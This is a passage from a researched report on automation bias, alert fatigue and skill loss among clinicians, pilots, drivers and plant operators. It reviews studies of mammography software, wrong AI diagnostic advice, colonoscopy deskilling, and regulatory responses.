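A wrong entry can also mislead everyone who uses the record later. PSNet's *Weighty Mistake* discusses a 17-month-old whose record listed a weight of 25 kg, about twice the correct figure. The child's mother noticed and phoned the clinic. If she had instead asked for a different medicine, the clinic would probably have prescribed another double dose, and the pharmacy might have checked that dose against the same wrong weight.

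### Why clinicians override drug alerts

Clinicians often dismiss safety alerts, as Lucca did. U.S. Pharmacist's *Technology Is a Double-Edged Sword* summarises an older study of 3.5 million electronic prescriptions, which set off 233,537 safety alerts. Doctors overrode more than 90% of the drug-interaction warnings and 77% of the allergy warnings. In KFF Health News's *Screen Flashes And Pop-Up Reminders*, an informatics researcher said that clinicians ignore 49% to 96% of safety notifications.

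Clinicians who override many alerts are not necessarily careless. According to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a guide published by a US government agency and last reviewed in 2024, most of these alerts have no clinical importance and clinicians should ignore them. But clinicians who get used to dismissing alerts also dismiss the few that matter, as happens with alarms in a control room. Some primary care clinicians in the US veterans' health system received more than 100 alerts a day. At 30 seconds each, reading and considering them would take at least 50 minutes a day.

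Some overrides lead to harm. In research that PSNet summarises, investigators reviewed antibiotic prescriptions where the prescriber had overridden an alert. They found that the overrides were associated with dosing errors, and in many cases the overdose reached the patient and caused symptoms. They then used their findings to remove some of the useless alerts.

Hospitals and software companies have been slow to do this more widely, partly for legal reasons. Developers may fear a lawsuit if they remove a warning and a patient later suffers the harm it described. Adding a warning carries little risk for them, but it takes up clinicians' time and attention. The same imbalance probably encourages process plants to add alarms.

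Clinicians seem to ignore a system that often interrupts them and is usually wrong, and to rely on one that confirms what they are about to do without interrupting, both of which save time on most days. It would therefore be misleading to describe them as people who trust computers too much.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Mammography has the longest record of doctors working with a computer's advice. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram so that the person reading it looks at them again. The studies in this part date from 2004 to 2015 and tested software much less accurate than current AI, but they still show how readers respond to a computer that is sometimes wrong.

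One leading product, ImageChecker, marked about 90% of cancers in early evaluations. It also placed an average of about two marks per case, and since very few women who attend screening have cancer, nearly all the marks were false alarms.

*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined what readers do when the software misses a cancer. The researchers gave 20 experienced British film readers 60 cases with ImageChecker's marks and asked which women should return for more tests. Half the cases were cancers, including 20 chosen because the software had missed them. It had marked the wrong place in 11 of these and nothing in the other nine.

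The readers did so badly that the researchers wondered whether the cases were too hard. To check, they showed the same mammograms, without the marks, to 19 other readers.

| Percentage of correct decisions | Readers with marks | Readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers not marked | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
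| Healthy cases without marks | 94% | 88% |

Many of the cases were hard, and six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. But even when the researchers left those six out, readers who saw the computer's marks caught 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers who didn't see the marks.

The researchers added the second group as an afterthought, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. The readers with marks may have been less inclined to call anyone back, since they called back fewer healthy women and did nine points worse on the cancers that the software had marked correctly. If that tendency lowered their results by nine points on every kind of cancer, 16 points of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers would still be unexplained. A lack of skill is unlikely to explain the gap, since 12 of the readers with marks were radiologists, compared with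 six of the others.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could have misled readers. Some may have ended their search early, which would be close to complacency. Others may have seen something odd but decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. ImageChecker's designers meant it only to draw attention to suspicious areas, and gave readers no reason to treat an unmarked area as healthy.

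The readers' reliance was reasonable, though, given what they knew. All 20 had used the software in an earlier trial, in which no more than a quarter of the unmarked cases in any set were cancers. In the new set, a third of the unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody had told the readers. Five of the ten who returned a questionnaire thought the marks had been more useful this time because fewer were distracting. In real screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, a missing mark is almost always correct. The experiment is good evidence of how a reader can be misled, but it can't show how many cancers readers miss for this reason in practice.

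### What happened in ordinary practice

In everyday use, the software's most visible effect was that radiologists called back more healthy women. Seven of 43 mammography facilities in three US states adopted it between 1998 and 2002. Their radiologists correctly cleared 90.2% of healthy women before adoption and 87.2% after, and the biopsy rate rose by almost 20%. The rate of cancers found hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. The share of cancers that radiologists caught rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with the software had cancer, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

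A larger study, covering 1.6 million mammograms up to 2006, found a smaller drop in the share of cancer-free mammograms correctly cleared, from 91.9% to 91.4%, and no change in the share of cancers caught. By the time NEJM Clinician summarised the study, radiologists were using the software for almost three quarters of US screening mammograms.

Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, studied digital mammograms, which had replaced film. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that chance could explain. But the 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without the software were significantly more likely to miss a cancer when they had it. This comparison of radiologists with themselves is the closest result from ordinary practice to that of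 Alberdi and colleagues. However, the radiologists may have seen different kinds of patients in the two settings, and the researchers did not record where the software had placed its marks.

US clinics thus adopted the software widely before anyone knew whether it helped. Its approval rested on tests with selected sets of images, and insurers paid extra for its use. Poor job design may explain some of the disappointing results, but software that marks two harmless spots on a typical healthy woman's images would hinder a reader even in a well-designed job.

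### Wrong suggestions and experienced radiologists

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested a newer kind of advice. Older software pointed to places on an image, whereas their supposed AI system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale radiologists use to report how suspicious a mammogram is.

The 27 radiologists first read ten mammograms with correct suggestions, which gave them reason to trust the system. They then read 40 more, and the researchers had supplied a wrong category for 12 of them.

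| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to reach the correct answer, but still got more than half of these cases wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious the mammogram was. A hospital that assessed its staff only while the AI was working well would see no reason to give difficult cases to senior radiologists.

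The table exaggerates the harm in one respect, because it compares wrong advice with right advice, and some of the gap comes from losing the benefit of a correct suggestion. The researchers would have needed to know how well the same radiologists read the same mammograms alone to measure how far wrong advice misled them. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since neighbouring categories can lead to similar treatment.

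Other evidence on experience is mixed. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* notes that confidence in one's own decisions protects against automation bias, but that long familiarity with a device can lead clinicians to doubt their instincts. Experience also helps only while people keep the skills they gained from it, and research on colonoscopy suggests that regular use of AI may weaken those skills.

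The experiment did not show whether the radiologists looked less carefully or looked properly and then changed their minds. Dratsch told RSNA (2023), the radiologists' society that published the work, that the team planned to use eye tracking to study how radiologists decide.

### Trials with deliberately wrong AI advice

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, compared clinicians' accuracy with and without AI, which Dratsch and colleagues had not done. They asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73% accurate. Predictions from an ordinary AI model raised that figure by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points.

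The harm from a biased prediction was therefore about four times as large as the benefit from an ordinary one. On these figures, the AI would do more good than harm overall if fewer than about one in five of its predictions were biased. Some clinicians also saw an image that highlighted what the model had relied on. This did not significantly reduce the harm, although such explanations are often proposed as a way to help people check AI.

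A language model explains its advice in fluent text, which might make errors easier to spot or more persuasive. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned half the doctors to receive advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

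Doctors given advice without planted errors averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Because the faulty advice contained errors in only half the cases, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. The trial was small and, like the mammography experiment, compared wrong advice with right advice. Still, many of the doctors followed the errors even though they had time, other reference sources and recent training in this problem.

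Newer language models make fewer mistakes than the one in this trial. That reduces the total harm, but it also gives doctors fewer chances to learn what the remaining mistakes look like. The researchers chose how often the advice would be wrong, so the trial did not measure how often such advice would mislead doctors in a real clinic.

People may follow wrong advice from any source that seems competent. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians who received inaccurate advice on chest X-rays performed roughly 40% worse than those who received accurate advice. Whether the researchers attributed the advice to an AI or to a human colleague made no difference. If that result generalizes, some of what researchers call automation bias is ordinary deference to advice. Software could still do more damage than a colleague, because it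 can give the same wrong answer in hundreds of hospitals.

A model can also mislead a doctor by leaving something out. Shin gave four language models 64 invented radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated emergency, such as air trapped around a lung. When asked to report every significant finding, the models mentioned the emergency almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned the emergency in 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. One of the seven models in the wider study usually reported such dangers whatever the instruction.

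Shin's study included no doctors, so it does not show how often a clinician would miss the emergency. But a doctor who receives thorough, correct advice about a nodule has little reason to suspect that something was left out. The doctor is in much the same position as someone reading a mammogram that the computer left unmarked, except that the doctor's own question caused the omission. Telling the AI to report anything else important would be an easy precaution. In a small test, a second AI model with an open-ended instruction restored all the missing findings.

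### What US rules ask of the reviewing clinician

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from US regulation as a medical device, on the assumption that clinicians will check its advice. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. Software that analyses medical images, including mammograms, is not exempt.

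The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. Developers should tell clinicians what the software is for, what data it uses and how it arrives at its recommendations. Before the revision, software that gave a single recommendation rather than a list of options generally counted as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

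In this guidance, the FDA asks developers to make review possible, but it does not regulate how doctors practise. The guidance does not require clinicians to carry out the review or employers to allow time for it. The trials also give reason to doubt that access to the reasons behind the advice is enough. Doctors in the Pakistani trial could read the language model's advice in full and compare it with other sources, but errors in the advice still lowered their scores.

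Hospital accreditation could fill this gap, since accreditors inspect how hospitals organise their work. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued an alert about the safety of information technology in April 2015. As PSNet summarises it, the Commission recommended shared responsibility between developers and users, careful introduction of new systems and oversight by hospital leaders. In September 2025 the Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, published voluntary guidance on using AI responsibly, which advises hospitals to set policies, train staff, monitor how AI tools perform and report safety problems. Neither the alert nor the guidance gives a figure for how many cases a clinician can properly review in an hour.

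### Time and staffing

Requiring a review has limited value if the reviewer has no time to do it. Chan and Levitt both had formal authority to stop the dose. To make that authority an effective check, the hospital would have needed to staff the pharmacy for its busiest hours and have someone available to answer a nurse's question.

Employers have an incentive to do the reverse, because saving labour is one reason to buy the software. UCSF's decision to drop the check on its robot is a small example, and mammography is a larger one. In Britain two people normally read each screening mammogram. The trial that preceded Alberdi and colleagues' experiment was meant to test whether less qualified staff with ImageChecker could replace a radiologist as the second reader. The software made no significant difference to readers' average accuracy in that trial.

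A later randomised trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, was more encouraging, concluding that one reader using the software could be an alternative to two readers without it. The US studies mostly compared one reader using the software with one reader working without it, so the results do not conflict. More recently, the Swedish MASAI trial used modern AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

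A screening service that drops its second reader loses a colleague who might catch the first reader's mistakes. Uber lost a similar check when it reduced the staff in each test car to one operator. Uber did not treat that change as a safety decision, whereas the mammography researchers tested the software with the smaller staff and counted the cancers they found.

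## How skills fade when the machine does the work

Reliable automation encourages both complacency and loss of skill, but they are separate failures. An operator who watches the machine closely and notices a fault at once may still be unable to take over, because the machine has done the task for years and the operator has forgotten how. An alarm can make up for inattention, but only if the operator still knows what to do next.

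The skills at risk include manual ones, such as keeping an aircraft on its path, and mental ones, such as diagnosing a fault from conflicting readings. People can lose either kind through disuse. A trainee who has only ever worked with the automation on may never acquire them, and a refresher course can't restore a skill the trainee never had.

### What airline pilots keep and lose

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then retested them after four months without flying. The pilots still handled the controls well but had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

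Airline pilots fly often but leave much of the work to automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, in a full simulator. Eleven said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off while following the flight director's crossbars, but only two said they sometimes switched off the crossbars as well.

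The pilots' hand-flying skills were rusty but mostly intact. On arrival at the airport, flying by hand without the crossbars, they went off course once in 48 opportunities and missed an assigned altitude five times in 48. With the autopilot on, they never went off course and missed an assigned altitude once. They had more trouble holding their speed after abandoning an approach, when they had a lot to do at once.

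The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer, a skill none of them had been practising. They could still tune the equipment, but four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the approach. Four pilots read out an altitude from the chart but did not descend to it. Only one of the 16 completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

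The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then introduced three faults.

| Percentage of pilots who | Altimeter | Heading indicator | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Diagnosed the problem | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| Strayed from the altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | 75% | 38% | 94% |

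Almost every pilot noticed each fault, so missing the faults can't explain the mistakes that followed. In the airspeed test, which resembled the fault on Air France 447, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

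A real crew might have coped better, because the researchers told the co-pilot not to point out problems or suggest solutions. They also tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. Some pilots may never have been good at diagnosing faults. Pilots who sometimes practised diagnosis in their airline's training did no better than the rest, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

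Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session set off more stall warnings (a correlation of 0.76) and made more navigation errors (0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the automation is doing keep their mental skills in practice. If they are right, complacency can cause skill loss as well as missed failures. But attentive people may do better at everything, and 16 pilots are too few to settle the question.

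### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find an adenoma in a larger share of their examinations prevent more cancers. AI can help by marking possible growths on the screen.

Four Polish centres introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues could study how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least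 one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI or go without it, so something else that changed at the same time may have caused the drop. The drop remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex. A harder problem is that the number of examinations, counting those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* raises the possibility that busier doctors paid less attention to each patient. But the study counted only diagnostic examinations, which rose mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and so freed appointments for people on the waiting list. The doctors' total workload may therefore have risen much less. The new patients may also have differed from the earlier ones in ways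 that nobody recorded.

The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors, which accounts for about two thirds of the overall decline. Among the 14 men it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that chance could explain. Rates fell furthest at centres where they had started high, but unusually high rates tend to fall back anyway. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

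Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. They make this point to rule out other changes over time, but it also counts against rapid forgetting. They suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI, which would be closer to complacency carrying over to days when they had no machine to rely on.

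### Norway and Japan

Two other studies found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The Norwegian figures in the table are the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm, so they aren't directly comparable with the Polish rates.

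| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before using it. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors work without AI again. A temporary effect would also fit a lapse of attention better than a lost skill. However, the trial was not precise enough to rule out a moderate loss, and its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a drop of about five points.

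*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a hospital in Japan that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors can also improve in that time for other reasons, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

### Skills that trainees never learn

Experienced doctors at least have old skills to return to, but trainees may not. In *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) use the term "upskilling inhibition" for when automation keeps people from developing a skill in the first place. Samir Grover, who writes about gastroenterology, describes a trainee who does nearly all of their early colonoscopies with AI marking the growths. The trainee may never learn to search the bowel systematically, and may judge whether an examination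 was thorough by what the AI marked.

Nobody has yet followed such trainees for long enough to know. The results for the less experienced Norwegian doctors don't answer the question, because each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study. Better evidence comes from programming. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* The engineers with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards about what they had learned, while the others averaged 67%. The gap was especially large on questions about finding errors in the code, which is the skill they would need to check an AI's work. The trial covered a single task, so it can't show whether the engineers would have caught up with more experience.

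### Process operators

Bainbridge predicted that operators of automated plants would lose skills, but direct measurements of this loss still seem scarce. The closest comparison reported in Scientific American is a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When their employer withdrew it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The accountants could presumably look up what they had forgotten, which an operator may not have time to do in an emergency.

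For a rare procedure, operators need someone to correct them as well as a chance to practise. At Texas City, repeated start-ups on the real plant had reinforced the dangerous habit of filling the tower above the range of its level gauge, because nothing had gone badly wrong before.

### Advice to pilots and doctors

In January 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to promote manual flying. Europe's regulator, EASA, followed that April with a bulletin, which it revised on June 23, 2025. The revised version, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), encourages airlines to include manual flying in simulator training and, when feasible, on ordinary flights, but its recommendations are not mandatory. Some European airlines require full automation at all times except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain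 height.

EASA is more cautious about manual flying with passengers aboard than the FAA was in its 2022 circular. It wants airlines to choose the occasions based on the weather, traffic, workload and the crew's experience, and to check flight data for any increase in deviations. This caution is reasonable because practice on a real flight adds some risk.

The bulletin mainly concerns handling the aircraft, the skill Casner and colleagues found pilots had kept best. Pilots could follow its advice and still be poor at diagnosing a false airspeed reading. The researchers recommend more practice at the mental tasks, possibly on inexpensive computer-based simulators. They also think merely steering towards the flight director's crossbars probably isn't enough to keep pilots good at reading the instruments.

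Doctors have made similar proposals. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, recommends scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. Van de Sande and colleagues object to calling every such change deskilling. A doctor who puts less effort into spotting growths may put more into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. In their view, this "skill reallocation" becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need if the AI is missing or wrong.

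Recording assisted and unassisted work separately would be a useful first step, since a hospital that measures only assisted work can't tell whether its doctors are getting worse without help. Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that by October 2026 hospitals were introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. But Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

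### How much practice the rules require

US rules on practice vary widely between the four fields.

| Who | Practice or testing required |
|---|---|
| Pilot flying by sight without passengers | Can go almost two years without flying |
| Pilot flying on instruments | Can go six months without flying |
| Airline pilot | Three take-offs and landings every 90 days, plus regular checks |
| Nuclear plant operator | An operating test every year |
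| Pipeline controller | Simulator or tabletop training in recognising abnormal conditions |
| Driver using partial automation | None |
| Doctor using detection software | No general requirement to practise without it |

The two limits on how long pilots can go without flying reflect the finding that mental skills fade faster than hand skills. But airline pilots are rarely away for long. The pilots in the 747 study flew far more than these limits require and still made serious errors when the automation was off. A rule to address this would have to specify which tasks pilots must do without automation, and how often.

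Drivers get some practice even without a rule requiring it, because most owners of cars with hands-free systems still steer by hand on roads where the systems don't work. Doctors may get no practice working without AI if their hospital leaves it on all the time.

### When a lost skill matters

Robert Wachter, who investigated the antibiotic overdose in San Francisco, asked The New York Times about the Polish study, "So what? Is that important?" People have given up many skills to machines without much harm. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons could treat many of those complications without opening it. This is one surgeon's recollection,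 and the outcome depended on better tools arriving in time.

A drop in unaided detection would matter less if AI were always available in colonoscopy. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that AI increased detection among doctors at every skill level in a study of more than 334,000 US colonoscopies.

A rough calculation shows how much the AI's availability matters. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors gain this much when the AI is on, and do six points worse than they used to when it is off, they will find growths in more patients than before as long as it is on in at least 43% of examinations. But the researchers suspect that doctors in the trials' unaided groups had also got worse through using AI, which would exaggerate its benefit. If those doctors had also lost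 six points, AI would improve on the original standard by only 2.1 points, and would have to be on in at least 74% of examinations to raise detection overall.

Losing a skill can be harmful even if the machine is always available, because a running machine can still be wrong or incomplete. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that AI has a smaller or inconsistent benefit for detecting sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancerous. A doctor who has stopped searching independently could miss them even with the AI on. It is probably safe for pilots to get worse at navigating by radio beacons if their aircraft has dependable backups for its computers. But they still need to be able to recognise and handle a false airspeed reading, because the same fault can disconnect the autopilot and leave them to fly by hand.

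Responsibility is another reason to keep some skills. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises an *Annals of Internal Medicine* article in which two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that doctors must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes at diagnosis. They want doctors to keep weighing each patient's circumstances and accepting the risks of treatment. A doctor who can't match the AI at diagnosis might still do this well, but would need to know enough to recognise when the AI's diagnosis doesn't fit the patient.

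## How far the four fields' failures share a cause

People in cockpits, cars, control rooms and hospitals have missed failures they could have noticed. One possible common cause is that each field automated tasks faster than it redesigned the jobs of the people supervising the automation. If so, we would expect rules for those jobs to have appeared well after the automation did.

### How long the rules took

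The table compares the year each kind of automation was coming into wide use with the year of the first rule or standard that changed the supervisor's job. The last column gives the lag using other reasonable dates.

| Field | Automation coming into wide use | First rule or standard on the supervisor's job | Lag in years | Range with other dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1980, flight management computers | 2003, FAA prefers the title "pilot monitoring" | 23 | 15 to 58 |
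| Driving | 2019, a tenth of new US cars | 2024, EU requires distraction warnings in new models | 5 | 1 to 8 |
| Process control | 1981, US shipments of $420 million | 1999, EEMUA 191 on alarms | 18 | 10 to 34 |
| Medicine | 2009, US funding for electronic records | 2025, voluntary US guidance on AI | 16 | 6 to 27 |

Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) dates more elaborate autopilots and autothrottles to 1964, flight management computers to 1980, and fly-by-wire controls, in which computers carry out the pilot's commands, to 1988. The FAA's change of title came 15 years after fly-by-wire, and its detailed circular of 2022 came 58 years after the 1964 systems. Airbus also notes that crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and share work, became standard in the 1980s. If that counts as redesigning the job, aviation had hardly any lag.

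In process control, Honeywell installed the first distributed control systems in 1975. These systems spread computer control across a plant. *Three decades of DCS technology* (McMahon, 2005) reports that Honeywell's main rivals had followed by the early 1980s and that US shipments passed $1 billion in 1989. The lag is 10 years if measured from 1989 to the alarm guide of 1999, or 34 years if measured from 1975 to the US pipeline rule of 2009.

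For cars, I-Connect007's *10% of New Cars in the US Sold with Level 2 Autonomy* reports an estimate by the analyst firm Canalys that the share of new US cars with partial automation rose from under 2% to 10% in the year to mid-2019. Business Wire's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Continue to Expand, New Report Shows* (2024) reports that lane centring and adaptive cruise control had each passed 50% of new vehicles by model year 2023. The lag is one year if counted from 2023, or eight if counted from the first fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, although the rule is European and the Canalys figures are for the US.

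Medicine has no comparable date because hospitals adopted its many decision-support products at different times. The 1998 approval of mammography software would serve as well as the 2009 funding. The Joint Commission's 2015 alert could also replace the 2025 guidance, although it dealt less with the clinician's own work.

The rules came after the machines in every row, but the ranges overlap too much to show which field was slowest. The table is also weak evidence that this lag is a shared cause of the failures. Regulators seldom write rules for a problem before anyone has met it, so most new technologies would show some lag. Aviation has the longest lag in the table and a very good safety record. A rule may also change little in practice, as the alarm flood at Toledo showed.

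### The sequence the cases share

The accidents are a closer test of whether the failures share a cause. In the usual account, a machine works well for a long time and its supervisor checks it less. The machine then fails in a way the displays don't make obvious, and the supervisor has too little time or practice to recover.

| Case | Good record | Less checking | Failure not obvious on displays | Too little time or practice |
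|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (34 hours) |
| Asiana 214 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Both |
| Air France 447 | Yes | No | Partly | Both |
| San Antonio | Yes | Yes | Yes | Time (12 seconds) |
| Tempe | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Time (6 seconds) |
| 2003 blackout | No | Yes | Yes | Practice |
| Buncefield | No | Yes | Yes | No (2½ hours) |
| Texas City | No | No | Yes | Practice |
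| San Francisco overdose | Mixed | Yes | No | No |

Only the San Antonio crash clearly fits the shared explanation at every step. Asiana 214 comes close, but the main display showed the falling speed. On Air France 447, an alarm sounded almost at once, so closer monitoring would have helped the crew little. The operator at Texas City was watching a gauge that gave a wrong reading. In San Francisco, the computer warned the doctor and the pharmacist, and the nurse noticed the strange number of tablets.

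The three process control cases don't fit the first step of the sequence, because the equipment had failed before. But the staff had coped without a disaster, both with Buncefield's sticking gauge and in the earlier start-ups at Texas City. Air France and Airbus were similarly reassured by earlier losses of airspeed readings that had ended safely. People may therefore check less after a run of good outcomes, whether or not the machine was responsible for them.

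Less checking appears in seven of the nine cases, but that figure is weak evidence about accidents in general. Writers on complacency pick cases like these because they seem to illustrate it.

### Time, training and feedback

Time to act varied the most of the six parts of a supervisor's job. The Royal Majesty's officers had more than a day to find their error, and the San Antonio driver had seconds. People missed failures at both extremes, so shortage of time can't be the common cause, but it does limit the remedies. A second source of information could have saved the ship, whereas a driver who has looked away may need a car that brakes by itself.

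Training doesn't separate the fields neatly either, because both highly trained pilots and untrained drivers have missed failures. The content of training may matter more than the amount. The Boeing 747 pilots Casner and colleagues tested had practised only a few familiar instrument failures, and the Texas City operators had no simulator for start-ups.

A lack of feedback about errors is a better candidate for the shared cause. Aviation has the most feedback, because pilots fly alongside a colleague, recorders store flight data and pilots can report mistakes in confidence. Even so, Air France did not pass on enough of what its pilots had reported. BP investigated none of the earlier start-ups at Texas City. A car may warn a driver who looks away, but it doesn't afterwards point out the hazard the driver nearly missed, and a radiologist may never hear about a missed cancer. In all four fields,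 a person can check too little for years without finding out. This would explain why poor checking persists with unreliable equipment as well as reliable equipment.

The other parts of the supervisor's job explain less of the failures on their own. Information was poor in most cases, but often because a sensor or display was badly designed or maintained. Staffing contributed to the failures at Texas City and in Tempe. Nearly all the supervisors had the authority to step in, and their duty to watch was usually clear.

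### Could any job design work?

People may be unable to watch a very reliable machine well, however their employer arranges the work. Their minds wander more as a session goes on, even when they distrust the machine. But participants in the 1993 experiment monitored well when monitoring was their only task, and so did Thackray and Touchstone's students.

In those experiments the machine failed at least once or twice within a few hours. Nobody has run one in which people wait years for a failure, as many real supervisors do. When failures are that rare, the pessimists are probably right that instructions and good intentions won't keep people watching. But some changes depend less on watching, such as a display that compares the liquid entering a tank with the liquid leaving it. Such a display also changes the supervisor's job, so the pessimists' objection applies only to some kinds of redesign.

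### Misconduct and cost-cutting

Some supervisors broke the rules, including the Tempe operator and the drunk driver in Philadelphia. But misconduct doesn't explain why laboratory volunteers also monitored steady automation badly.

Misconduct may also depend on the machine. In an IIHS survey described in CBT News' *IIHS Study*, regular users of three partial automation systems said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on than without it. If the same people behave worse when the car steers itself, their character is only part of the explanation, although some may switch the system on to text.

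Cost-cutting is harder to distinguish from a slow redesign, because employers often automate to save labour, and leaving the job alone is the cheapest choice. It helps to ask what the employer knew. At Texas City, internal reviews had recommended a second board operator for start-ups, but BP ran the start-up with one. BP had already seen that the job was too big for one operator, so cost-cutting describes that decision better than a failure to notice how the work had changed.

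By contrast, the San Francisco hospital thought its robot made the pharmacists' check unnecessary, and Uber did not see the second person in its test cars as a safeguard. Both employers wanted to use less labour, but they also misunderstood what the job contributed to safety, which more money alone would not have corrected.

### The failures that supervisors caught

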